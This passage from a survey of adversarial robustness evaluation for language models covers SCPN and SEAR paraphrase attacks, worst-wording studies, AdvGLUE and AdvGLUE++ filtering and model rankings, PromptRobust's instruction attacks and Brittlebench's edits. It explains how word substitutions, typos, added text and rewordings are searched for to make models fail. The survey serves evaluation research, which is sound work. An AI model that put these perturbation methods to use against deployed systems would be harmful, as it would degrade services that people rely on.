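Multiplying the two figures for film reviews gives a rough estimate of valid breaks, 32% for SCPN and 14% for translation. Changing sentence structure therefore exposed failures that translation seldom found. But SCPN uses only the twenty most common templates in its training data. Retraining the classifier on SCPN's paraphrases lowered the share of broken film reviews from 41.8% to 31.4%, and Iyyer and colleagues warn that this drop shows robustness only to those templates.

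The name SCPN doesn't fully specify an attack. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) reports that the original paper and code did not explain how to choose a template. It therefore queried the target model with a paraphrase from each of ten templates and kept the one that best combined confusing the model with preserving the meaning. Another suite might choose a template at random and report a much weaker attack under the same name.

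### Replacement rules

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used round-trip translation to find edits that break a model on many texts at once. They translated each sentence x into French and Portuguese and back, and scored each resulting paraphrase x′ by

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

Here P(x′ | x) is the probability that the translation models turn x into x′, and P(x | x) is the probability that they return x unchanged. Without the division, good paraphrases of a sentence that has many of them would each score low, because the probability is spread among them. The researchers used human judgments to set the minimum score at 0.0008, so a paraphrase can pass even if it is 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence.

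When a paraphrase fools the model, the method extracts the change as a rule, such as "movie" to "film" or "What is" to "What's". It keeps rules whose paraphrases score as equivalent in at least 90% of cases. It then repeatedly adds the rule that breaks the most items not broken by the rules already chosen, giving more weight to closer paraphrases. The chosen rules are called semantically equivalent adversarial rules, or SEARs.

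Some very small edits caused errors. Doubling the question mark changed 3% of a reading comprehension model's right answers to wrong ones. Changing "color" to "colour" did the same to 2.2% of the right answers from a model that answers questions about pictures.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 people with graduate training in machine learning or language processing to write up to ten rules of their own, then to judge 20 SEARs per task. The participants' own rules turned about 3% of right answers into wrong ones on each of two tasks. The SEARs they accepted did so for 14.2% of right answers on picture questions and 10.9% on film reviews. However, they accepted an average of only 8.7 of the 20 SEARs for picture questions, so they thought many of the rules that passed the automatic scoring changed the meaning.

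SEARs come from paraphrases, but many of them change only part of a sentence. Replacing "movie" with "film" is a word substitution, and adding a question mark is a character edit. The method can't handle longer texts because the translation-based paraphrases become inaccurate.

### Average and worst wordings

A model can do well on average across several wordings of each item and still fail on one wording of most items. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured the difference between average and worst performance across wordings of general requests to chat models. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people corrected any that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. GPT-4 Turbo then estimated how likely each response was to beat its own, so a score of 50 means it judged the two equally good.

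| Model | Average of 11 wordings | Worst | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 1.1, 7 billion parameters | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |

Gemma has a higher average than the large Llama model but a slightly lower worst score, so the choice of measure can change which model looks better. The worst score also depends on the number of wordings. For the large Llama model, Cao and colleagues averaged the worst score over every possible set of wordings of a given size.

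| Wordings per request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst score | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 9.4 |

The decline slows but hasn't stopped at eleven wordings, so a worst score means little unless the number of wordings is reported with it. Part of the decline could be noise. If a model's responses or the evaluator's judgments vary between runs, the worst of eleven runs on the same wording will also fall below the average, as it did for people under AddSent. A tester can measure this effect by repeating the original request eleven times.

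The worst wording of a request for one model is rarely the worst for another. All three Llama models shared the same worst wording for only 2% of requests, and both Gemma models did for 13%. If each model's worst wording were picked at random from the eleven, these figures would be about 0.8% and 9%.

Cao and colleagues also compared the models' full rankings of the wordings using Kendall's W, which equals 1 if the rankings are identical. W was 0.44 for the three Llama models and 0.55 for the two Gemma models, which they call moderate agreement, but random rankings would average 0.33 and 0.50. These values imply an average correlation between two models' rankings of only about 0.16 for Llama and 0.10 for Gemma. If a suite stores only the worst wording for an older model, that wording would therefore test a new model little better than one picked at random.

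Newer models' accuracy also varies with wording. *The Wording Effect* (2026) tested eight models on three benchmarks. On average, the share of items a model answered correctly under every wording was 74.7 percentage points lower than the share it answered correctly under at least one. GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4 scored above 93% on the usual wording of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but answered fewer than 40% of the problems correctly under every wording.

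Rewording also turned wrong answers into right ones. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it corrected Mistral-7B's errors on 37.6% of items and introduced errors on 9.0%. A model that already scores 93% can gain at most 7 points from rewording, so a score on one wording is more likely to overstate robustness for strong models.

Invalid paraphrases have a large effect on measures of this kind. If one paraphrase in 50 changes the right answer, 18% of ten-paraphrase sets (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would contain at least one such mistake, and a perfect model would appear to fail on those items. Crowdworkers judged that about 18% of SCPN's outputs were not paraphrases, and at that rate 86% of ten-paraphrase sets would contain a mistake. A suite that uses more wordings per item therefore needs a stricter check that each one preserves the meaning.

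*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models misuse stored memories about a user, found much smaller effects. Its researchers reworded 50 test items and compared failure rates on one type of misuse. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate went from 36% to 34%, Llama 4 Maverick's from 70% to 64% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%.

This doesn't contradict the studies of worst wordings, because individual items can change in both directions while the total stays stable. The fall from 36% to 34% is a net change of one item, which could mean that one item changed, or that ten failures became successes and nine successes became failures. The result supports *PersistBench*'s claim that its failures don't depend on one wording, but it doesn't show how many items would survive ten rewordings.

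### Whether paraphrase includes synonym substitution

Every valid synonym swap is, by definition, a paraphrase. For example, "Spotless performance by the actor" paraphrases "Perfect performance by the actor". A model's survival rate under the best attack that can use any paraphrase is therefore no higher than its rate under the best attack limited to valid synonym swaps.

A paraphrase test isn't necessarily broader than a synonym test, because it contains only a few of the possible paraphrases. A 20-word sentence can have millions of synonym variants, and ten paraphrases may include none of them. BERT's classifier failed on "spotless", but a test that rewords the phrase as "The actor performed perfectly" would not include that word.

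The paraphrasing method also determines how many synonyms a test contains. SCPN mostly avoids changing words, while round-trip translation mostly changes words and keeps the structure. A suite that uses only SCPN may therefore barely test synonyms, and one that uses only translation may add little to a synonym test. Unlike TextFooler, neither method chooses words by searching for the model's weak points.

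Different kinds of rewording also affect models differently. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) sorted prompt changes by linguistic type and tested five models on 120 tasks. Changing word forms improved summarization by 23.6% for Command R+ but worsened it by about 16% for two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Averaging all paraphrase types into a single score would hide such differences.

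A distracting sentence isn't a paraphrase, because it adds information that the original doesn't contain. A model could give the same answer to every rewording of a question and still take its answer from an added sentence about Central Park.

### Machine-written paraphrases and human wording

Model-written paraphrases tend to be well written, partly because researchers want them to be. Cao and colleagues required fluent wording and excluded flawed prompts, such as those with missing words, because they wanted to know whether models fail even on well-written requests. This makes failures harder to blame on poor wording, but it leaves out the fragments and muddled sentences that some users type.

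Tidy paraphrases can still differ a lot from the original. In Cao and colleagues' set, the number of word edits needed to turn one version of a request into another averaged 72% of the versions' length.

A language model may also refuse to paraphrase some texts. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a model asked to reword 53,966 benchmark questions refused 31 (0.06%), mostly because of explicit language. But a test of a content filter would contain many more such texts, and the refusals would remove the items that matter most.

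Ribeiro and colleagues compared machine and human rewordings. Crowdworkers had ten attempts to make the model fail by rewording a text without changing its meaning. Separate judges decided whether the rewordings meant the same as the originals.

| | Picture questions | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only people succeeded | 16% | 15% |
| Only the machine succeeded | 18% | 16% |
| Both succeeded | 18% | 10% |
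| Average characters changed by people | 18.1 | 43.3 |
| Average characters changed by the machine | 6.2 | 9.0 |

People and the machine succeeded about equally often, but on partly different items. People made much larger changes. They turned "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?" and used details from the picture to expand "How many suitcases?" into a question about suitcases on a shelf. The machine found small changes that people missed, such as replacing "men" with "males".

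This comparison shows that machine paraphrases can miss failures that human rewordings expose. But it used translation systems from 2018, and current language models can restructure sentences far more freely. The crowdworkers were also trying to break a model, so their rewordings may not resemble what ordinary users write.

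## AdvGLUE and the agreement between attacks

AdvGLUE, the 2021 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, combines many of the attacks described so far. Its developers also published ten models' scores on eleven categories of test item, so readers can check whether a model that does well against one attack also does well against the others.

### Tasks and attack methods

Wang and colleagues chose five tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of English language tasks. In SST-2, a model judges the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and in QQP it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The other three are MNLI, RTE and QNLI. Wang and colleagues left out the GLUE task CoLA because it had no well-defined automatic attacks.

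AdvGLUE has 14 attack methods. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and SememePSO substitute words, TextBugger makes typos, and CompAttack combines these kinds of edit. SCPN, AdvFever and T3 reword sentences. AdvFever uses a set of 23 templates, while T3 alters a network's internal representation of a sentence and turns the result back into text. Two more methods add text, either fixed phrases such as "and true is true" or random web addresses and user names.

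The last four methods are sets of human-written examples. AdvSQuAD adapts Jia and Liang's distracting sentences to QNLI. CheckList and StressTest supply templates about negation, the order of events and arithmetic. These two sources also supply the methods that add text, so the 14 methods come from 12 sources.

The fourth human-written set is ANLI (Adversarial NLI). People wrote entailment items that fooled a model, then wrote harder ones after the model was trained further on the first items. In one item, a Slovakian fashion model appears on the cover of *Vogue Italia*, and the task is to decide whether it follows that she lives in Italy. The text neither supports nor contradicts this, but the mention of Italy may mislead a language model.

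ANLI items are new texts rather than perturbations of existing ones, so they have no unedited version for comparison. The same is true of the human-written examples in CheckList and StressTest. A wrong answer may therefore reflect weak reasoning rather than sensitivity to an edit.

AdvGLUE's hidden test set has 4,978 items. Word substitutions make up 25% of them, typos 19%, CompAttack's mixed edits 7%, added text 20%, rewording 14% and human-written sets 15%. AdvGLUE therefore covers all four attack families, but it includes far fewer kinds of edit in some than in others.

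### What the filters removed

The automatic attacks need a model to search against. Wang and colleagues used three surrogates, or stand-in models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They then filtered the word-level attacks' successes in four steps:

1. A text that fooled one surrogate had to fool the other two as well.
2. The attack could change no more than 15% of the words.
3. At least four of five trained crowdworkers had to agree on the label.
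4. The label that most of them chose had to match the original.

For the rewording attacks, the second step kept the texts that were most similar to their originals. The table shows the share of successful attacks removed at each step, averaged over the five word-level methods.

| Task | No transfer | Too many edits | Annotators disagreed | Label changed | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
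| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

With the rewording attacks included, the filters removed an average of 86% to 96% of successes, depending on the task. TextFooler fooled the surrogates on 95.4% of film-review sentences, but its success rate fell to 9.0% after filtering. After filtering, every attack's success rate was below 11% on every task. AdvFever had almost no effect even before filtering, and none of its texts for QNLI or QQP passed the filters.

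The paper's abstract attributes the loss of around 90% of the adversarial examples to changed meanings or misled annotators. The table doesn't support this. Most of the rejected texts failed the transfer test or had too many edits, and neither result shows that a text is invalid. The annotators rejected only 10% to 14% of all successful attacks, although these made up 53% to 71% of the texts they saw.

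Some of those rejections would have happened without any edits. On unedited items, the average annotator was right 89.2% of the time on SST-2 and 80.4% on MNLI. If annotators' mistakes were independent, requiring at least four out of five to choose the right label would reject about 9% of unedited SST-2 items and 25% of unedited MNLI items.

Annotators rejected typo attacks much less often than synonym attacks. On film-review sentences, they rejected 22% of the TextBugger (typo) texts and 63% of the TextFooler (synonym) texts. On MNLI, they rejected 35% and 78%. These figures support the view that small character edits usually keep the correct answer and that automatically chosen synonyms often change it.

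The filters still let some invalid items through. In one example from Wang and colleagues, SCPN changed "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" to "You can learn MMA at 24?" The second question in the pair is "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?" The two questions now match, but the label is "not equivalent", so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

Wang and colleagues report human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the filtered items, depending on the task. They calculated this by comparing one randomly chosen annotator with the majority vote of all five, including that annotator. Items were kept only if at least four of the five agreed, so the expected accuracy could not be below 80%. The reported accuracy is therefore not an independent measure of how well people do on the suite.

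### Scores of the first ten models

Four of the models in the table were trained with methods intended to make them more robust (SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT). The name in brackets after each method is the model it started from.

| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| SMART (RoBERTa) | 92.62 | 53.71 |
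| FreeLB (RoBERTa) | 92.28 | 50.47 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| InfoBERT (RoBERTa) | 89.06 | 46.04 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| SMART (BERT) | 85.70 | 30.29 |

ELECTRA had the highest score on GLUE but ranked eighth on AdvGLUE. Robust training helped little. SMART raised RoBERTa's average by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4, and InfoBERT did worse than ordinary RoBERTa.

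ELECTRA's score fell from 93.16 to 41.69 on a selected set of hard texts. The word-level items in this set are only the texts that passed all four filters, and TextFooler produced such texts for fewer than one film-review sentence in ten. The scores can therefore be used to compare models but not to estimate how often an attack succeeds.

Selecting items this way can also be unfair to some models. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered ordinary test items against one model at a time and then tested 18 models on the selected items. Scores fell most for models built on the one used as the filter, the rankings changed with the choice of filter, and annotators had low agreement on the selected items.

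AdvGLUE's annotators address the last of these problems. On the first, Wang and colleagues point out that ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa, which is closely related to two surrogates, so the examples are also difficult for models that aren't close relatives of the surrogates. This is reasonable evidence that the attacks transfer, but one comparison can't show that other surrogates would produce the same ranking.

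### Whether the attacks rank models alike

If a suite with only TextFooler put models in the same order as a suite with every attack, developers who only wanted to choose between models might not need the other attacks. Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement. It is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

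ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Wang and colleagues published the scores but not these correlations, which are this reference's own calculation.

The table gives each model's rank in five of the eleven categories. Tied models share the average of their ranks.

| Model | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Typos | ANLI | AdvSQuAD |
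| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALBERT | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| DeBERTa | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| SMART (RoBERTa) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| T5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| RoBERTa | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| InfoBERT (RoBERTa) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5.5 |
| FreeLB (RoBERTa) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| SMART (BERT) | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ELECTRA | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| BERT | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

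The first seven models have the same ranks under TextFooler and BERT-Attack. The ranks of the other three differ by 2, 1 and 1 places, so Σd² = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/990 = 0.96. The next table gives the correlation between TextFooler and every other category, with item counts from Wang and colleagues.

| Category | Type of item | Items | Tasks | Correlation with TextFooler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
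| BERT-Attack | Word substitution | 324 | 5 | 0.96 |
| SememePSO | Word substitution | 496 | 5 | 0.93 |
| CompAttack | Mixed word and character edits | 362 | 5 | 0.93 |
| TextBugger | Typos | 933 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Distraction | Added text | 1,013 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Syntax | Rewording | 672 | 5 | 0.83 |
| CheckList | Human-written templates | 303 | 3 | 0.67 |
| StressTest | Numerical reasoning | 194 | 1 | 0.64 |
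| ANLI | Human-written items | 193 | 1 | 0.32 |
| AdvSQuAD | Distracting sentences | 57 | 1 | 0.26 |

For these ten models, TextFooler gives nearly the same ranking as the other word-level attacks and a similar ranking to attacks that add text or reword the input. It is much less useful for predicting how the models rank on ANLI and AdvSQuAD.

### How far to trust the correlations

The low correlations with ANLI and AdvSQuAD are mostly due to FreeLB and ELECTRA, which rank seventh and ninth under TextFooler but near the top on both human-written sets. Without these two, TextFooler's correlation rises from 0.32 to 0.90 with ANLI and from 0.26 to 0.66 with AdvSQuAD.

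Ten models are also too few for precise estimates. Treating them as a random sample gives a rough 95% interval of −0.4 to 0.8 for the correlation with ANLI, and 0.4 to 0.96 for the correlation with rewording. The real uncertainty is greater because six of the ten models are versions of BERT or RoBERTa.

Some scores are also imprecise. With 57 items, an AdvSQuAD score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points. On ANLI, the models ranked fifth to eighth differ by only five correct answers out of 193. All the AdvSQuAD items have the same correct label, "not answered", so a model that always gave that answer would score 100%. SMART (BERT) got one item right, which suggests it almost always chose the other label.

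The high correlations may partly reflect how Wang and colleagues selected the items. The word-level and rewording attacks used the same surrogates and the same transfer filter, so their texts may exploit weaknesses those surrogates share. It is less clear whether this applies to added text, because Wang and colleagues say those items needed no filtering but also present one as an example of a text that fooled all three surrogates.

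The choice of tasks could explain some of the disagreement, since the TextFooler score is an average over five tasks and ANLI belongs only to MNLI. But it can't easily explain why ELECTRA tied for second on ANLI when it had the lowest AdvGLUE score of all ten models on MNLI, at 14.6% and 20.2% on the task's two parts.

ANLI may be closer to an ordinary test of language understanding than TextFooler is, since the models' GLUE averages have a rank correlation of 0.75 with their ANLI scores and 0.35 with their TextFooler scores. If so, ANLI's disagreement with TextFooler doesn't show that TextFooler misses a kind of perturbation. This comparison also depends heavily on ELECTRA.

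Two attacks could rank models in the same order and still break different items. DeBERTa answered 65.1% of the TextFooler items and 74.9% of the typo items correctly. If the two sets contained edited versions of the same sentences, these scores would be consistent with DeBERTa withstanding both attacks on between 40.0% and 65.1% of those sentences.

Accuracy also differs between the attacks. DeBERTa scored 65.1% on TextFooler items but 47.2% on items with added distracting text. A developer who had only the TextFooler result could guess that DeBERTa would rank near the top on the distraction items, but not that it would get more than half of them wrong.

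### GPT-4 and the move to AdvGLUE++

Researchers soon applied AdvGLUE to prompted models. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) used it to compare successive versions of the same models. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reported average accuracies of 67.4% for GPT-3.5 and 78.4% for GPT-4 on the hidden test set, each with its best prompt. The best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard scored 65.8%. GPT-4's accuracy on the matching unedited items was 88.3%, so it lost about 10 points, compared with 27 for the leaderboard model. Warning the models about typos and replaced synonyms made no significant difference.

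GPT-4's errors varied widely between attacks. *DecodingTrust* calls the figures below attack success rates, but they are error rates on stored texts.

| Attack | GPT-4's error rate |
| --- | --- |
| TextBugger | 9.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 23.7% |
| SCPN | 37.5% |
| StressTest, added phrases | 37.2% |
| ANLI | 36.8% |
| AdvSQuAD | 0% |

GPT-4's average error rate was 19.8% on the five word-level attacks and 31.6% on the five that add text or reword it. The word-level texts had caused errors in BERT and RoBERTa, so GPT-4's error rate on them may be lower only because they transfer less well to it. A live search against GPT-4 could cause more errors.

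*DecodingTrust* introduced AdvGLUE++ to get stronger attacks on this kind of model. It ran TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO and SemAttack (another word-level method) against three open chat models: Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. The attacks used the probability of each possible answer given the prompt in place of a classifier's score for each label.

AdvGLUE++ is much larger than AdvGLUE but covers fewer types of attack. It has 38,054 items, according to *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing language models, and none come from methods that add text, reword sentences or use human-written examples.

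GPT-4's average fell to between 55.6% and 63.3%, depending on which chat model the attacks had targeted. The choice of target also changed which attack looked strongest. SemAttack's texts caused the most errors in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the target was Alpaca or StableVicuna. When the target was Vicuna, TextFooler's texts caused the most errors, at 60.9% compared with 40.6% for SemAttack. One word-level attack may therefore be stronger than another only on texts found by attacking a particular model.

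Some of the lower scores probably come from invalid items. The description of how AdvGLUE++ was built mentions no step in which people filtered out such items, as they did for AdvGLUE. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people read film reviews and gave the expected label to 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of those edited by nine word-level attacks. For five of the nine attacks, they gave the wrong label to more than a quarter of the edited texts.

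As in entailment tasks, a small change in meaning can easily change the correct answer on QQP. GPT-4 scored 92.2% on AdvGLUE's filtered QQP items but 23.1% on the AdvGLUE++ QQP items made with Alpaca. Guessing would give about 50% if the labels were balanced. Such a low score could mean that the attacks found a real weakness or that many pairs no longer match their stored labels.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

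Researchers still use both suites. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), for example, measured the robustness of compressed language models by how much their accuracy fell from GLUE to AdvGLUE++. *aiXamine* (2026) reports scores on both suites for several models from 2024 and 2025. The averages below weight the five tasks equally.

| Model | AdvGLUE average | AdvGLUE, MNLI | AdvGLUE, RTE | AdvGLUE++ average | AdvGLUE++, RTE |
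| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 | 85.4% | 86.8% | 90.1% | 68.9% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.2% | 73.6% | 90.1% | 64.0% | 52.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 72.2% | 52.1% | 81.5% | 53.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 72.1% | 53.7% | 88.9% | 51.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 50.4% | 90.1% | 54.1% | 46.7% |

AdvGLUE still separates some of these models. Gemini 3 is well ahead and GPT-5 is second. The other three are within about one point of each other, which is less than the margin of error of roughly four points on each average. RTE no longer distinguishes Gemini 3, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and most of the spread comes from MNLI.

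These averages are not directly comparable with the scores on the 2021 leaderboard. The platform's version of AdvGLUE has 576 items, apparently from the public development set instead of the hidden test set. Those items have been online since 2021, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Models have more room to improve on AdvGLUE++, but an unknown share of their apparent errors may come from wrong labels. On RTE, which has two possible answers, models that get about 90% of AdvGLUE's items right do little better than guessing on AdvGLUE++. Until someone checks a sample of the labels, a higher score could mean that a model is more robust or that it more often gives the original answer to questions whose correct answer has changed.

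A model can also score low because it doesn't answer in the required format. In the 2025 *aiXamine* results, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 0% on AdvGLUE's film reviews and on RTE. Random guessing would get about half of these right, so the model's answers were probably in the wrong format. *aiXamine* treats the result as a loss of robustness, but its adversarial robustness table lacks the scores on unedited text that would show whether the model also failed without an attack.

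## PromptRobust and Brittlebench, two suites for prompted models

AdvGLUE's attacks edit the text a model has to judge. A prompted model also reads an instruction, such as "Classify this review as positive or negative", and a change to the instruction can affect its answer to every item. PromptRobust (2023), by Zhu and colleagues, attacks the instruction and does not change the items. Brittlebench (2026), by Romanou and colleagues, makes random edits to the questions in existing benchmarks.

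The most harmful edits differed between the two suites. In PromptRobust, replacing words lowered scores the most. In Brittlebench, typos and irregular spacing lowered every model's score by several points, while paraphrases lowered all but one model's score by about a point or less.

### How PromptRobust attacks an instruction

Zhu and colleagues write a model's input as [P, x], where P is the instruction and x is the item. An ordinary attack looks for a change to x that makes the model fail on that item. A prompt attack looks for a change δ to P that raises the model's total loss over a whole dataset:

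max over δ of Σ L(f([P + δ, x]), y)

Here f is the model, y is the right answer to x, L is the loss, and the sum runs over every item. The attack must test each candidate edit on the whole dataset, and it averaged about 100 passes. To reduce the number of model calls, the researchers used samples, such as 200 items per GLUE task for ChatGPT.

PromptRobust began with nine models and dropped three that did badly even with unedited instructions. For each dataset, it used instructions in four styles, which either described the task or gave the model a role, with or without three worked examples. It kept the three best instructions in each style, 12 in total. Applying seven attacks to each gave 84 attacked instructions per model and dataset. Every remaining model except GPT-4 had its own attacks. Five models and 13 datasets would make 5,460 attacked instructions, but Vicuna and Llama 2 produced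 meaningless output on four datasets, and removing those 672 instructions leaves 4,788.

Four of the attacks search for damaging edits. TextBugger and DeepWordBug make typos, while TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words. StressTest adds a fixed phrase, such as "and true is true", and CheckList adds a random string of ten letters and digits. For the seventh attack, GPT-4 wrote versions of the instruction in six other languages, and Google's translation service translated them back into English.

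The suite reports a performance drop rate (PDR), which is the share of the original score that the model loses:

PDR = 1 − (score with the attacked instruction / score with the original)

If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the PDR is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. The formula resembles the attack success rate, but the PDR also counts wrong answers that an edit turns into right ones. These gains offset the losses, and the PDR is negative if the gains are larger.

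| Attack | Edit to the instruction | Average | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Attack | Word substitution | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| TextFooler | Word substitution | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Translation | New wording | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| TextBugger | Typos | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| DeepWordBug | Typos | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| CheckList | Random string | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
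| StressTest | Fixed phrase | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Vicuna and Llama 2 raise the average losses. Across all seven attacks, they lost 69% and 51% of their scores, respectively, while the other four models lost between 8% and 18%. But Vicuna and Llama 2 aren't the reason word substitution ranks first, because BERT-Attack, which substitutes words, was the most damaging attack for all six models.

Zhu and colleagues measured GPT-4's average PDR of 0.08 using instructions they had optimised against ChatGPT, because searching against GPT-4 would have cost too much. Such instructions transferred poorly to other models. Those that BERT-Attack found for ChatGPT lowered the scores of two Google models, UL2 and T5-large, by 8% and 5%. Running BERT-Attack directly on these models lowered their scores by 16% and 21%. A direct attack on GPT-4 would probably have lowered its score further too.

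### Invalid instructions and unrecognised answers

An invalid edit does more damage in an instruction than in a single item, because it spoils the test for the whole dataset. TextFooler once changed "calculate the answer to the following problem" to "calculate the address to the following problem". Zhu and colleagues asked five people whether the attacked instructions in a sample of 100 still meant the same as the originals. The sample excluded the two attacks that only add text. The judges accepted at least 85% of the instructions. One instruction they rejected contained the phrase "pause between 'positive' and 'negative' to describe its thoughtful".

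Leaving out the rejected instructions lowered TextFooler's average only from 0.31 to 0.29 and BERT-Attack's from 0.33 to 0.31. CheckList's average rose from 0.12 to 0.16 even though nobody had judged its instructions, so the two sets of averages must also differ in some other way.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from answers in an unexpected form. Zhu and colleagues also combined attacked instructions with AdvGLUE's items. GPT-4 averaged 66.9% with the original instructions, 64.3% with instructions altered by DeepWordBug and 10.7% with those altered by TextFooler. On film reviews, it scored 0% with the instruction altered by BERT-Attack. The form of the answers is the likely cause, as with the Qwen model that scored 0% on this task. The altered instruction probably no longer led GPT-4 to answer "positive" or "negative", and the scoring program counted its other answers as wrong.

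Instructions that included worked examples, which show a model what form the answer should take, were more robust. Attacks lowered the score by 21% on average for these instructions, compared with 33% to 34% for instructions without examples.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much the scoring method affects apparent sensitivity to prompt wording. They gave seven models 12 prompt templates and scored the answers both with simple automatic rules and with another language model as judge. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 points with the rules and 0.5 with the judge. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates was 0.30 with the rules and 0.92 with the judge.

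Those templates were ordinary rewordings, so the result doesn't show that PromptRobust's attacks, which were found by search, would lose their effect under a better scoring method. Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues report that when people checked one model's answers on each of six benchmarks, only 73% of the questions were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12.

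PromptRobust's attacks remain in use. *Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026) introduces NoisyPromptBench, which contains rewritten instructions and four types of edit based on PromptRobust's approach. The paper also trains models on edits from DeepWordBug, TextFooler, CheckList and StressTest, so those models' scores on similar edits may not carry over to other kinds of edit.

### Brittlebench's edits and validity check

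Brittlebench uses six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers dozens of school and professional subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also uses GSM8K and the programming tasks in HumanEval. Romanou and colleagues sort its edits into four groups, shown here with invented examples.

| Group | Edits | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word manipulation | Typos, extra spaces, joined or split words, dropped function words | Perfcet perfor mance by actor |
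| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends | """""Perfect performance by the actor""""" |
| Added context | A persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement | You are a film critic. Perfect performance by the actor |
| Paraphrase | New words, new grammar or free rewording | The actor performed perfectly |

None of the "word manipulation" edits replaces a word with a synonym. The edit most similar to TextFooler's is in the paraphrase group, where GPT-4o rewords a question. Unlike TextFooler, GPT-4o does this without using the tested model's responses.

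To check validity, the researchers focused on the four edits most likely to remove information: typos, dropped function words, joined words and split words. GPT-5 judged that five of 2,400 edited questions had lost information needed for the answer, so 99.8% passed. In one type of failure, an edit broke up a phrase such as "greater than".

Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of cases. If GPT-5 also passed nearly every question in that sample, most of the 6% of disagreements must be questions that it passed and the experts rejected. The true failure rate could then be several per cent, higher than GPT-5's labels suggest. That would matter because Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 4.3 points to typos. The paraphrases seem more reliable, since about 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5 on a five-point quality scale.

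### How much accuracy the models lost

The table shows the drop in percentage points for each group, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the most damaging edit in the group. The prompts included no worked examples.

| Model | Unedited accuracy | Word manipulation | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
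| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
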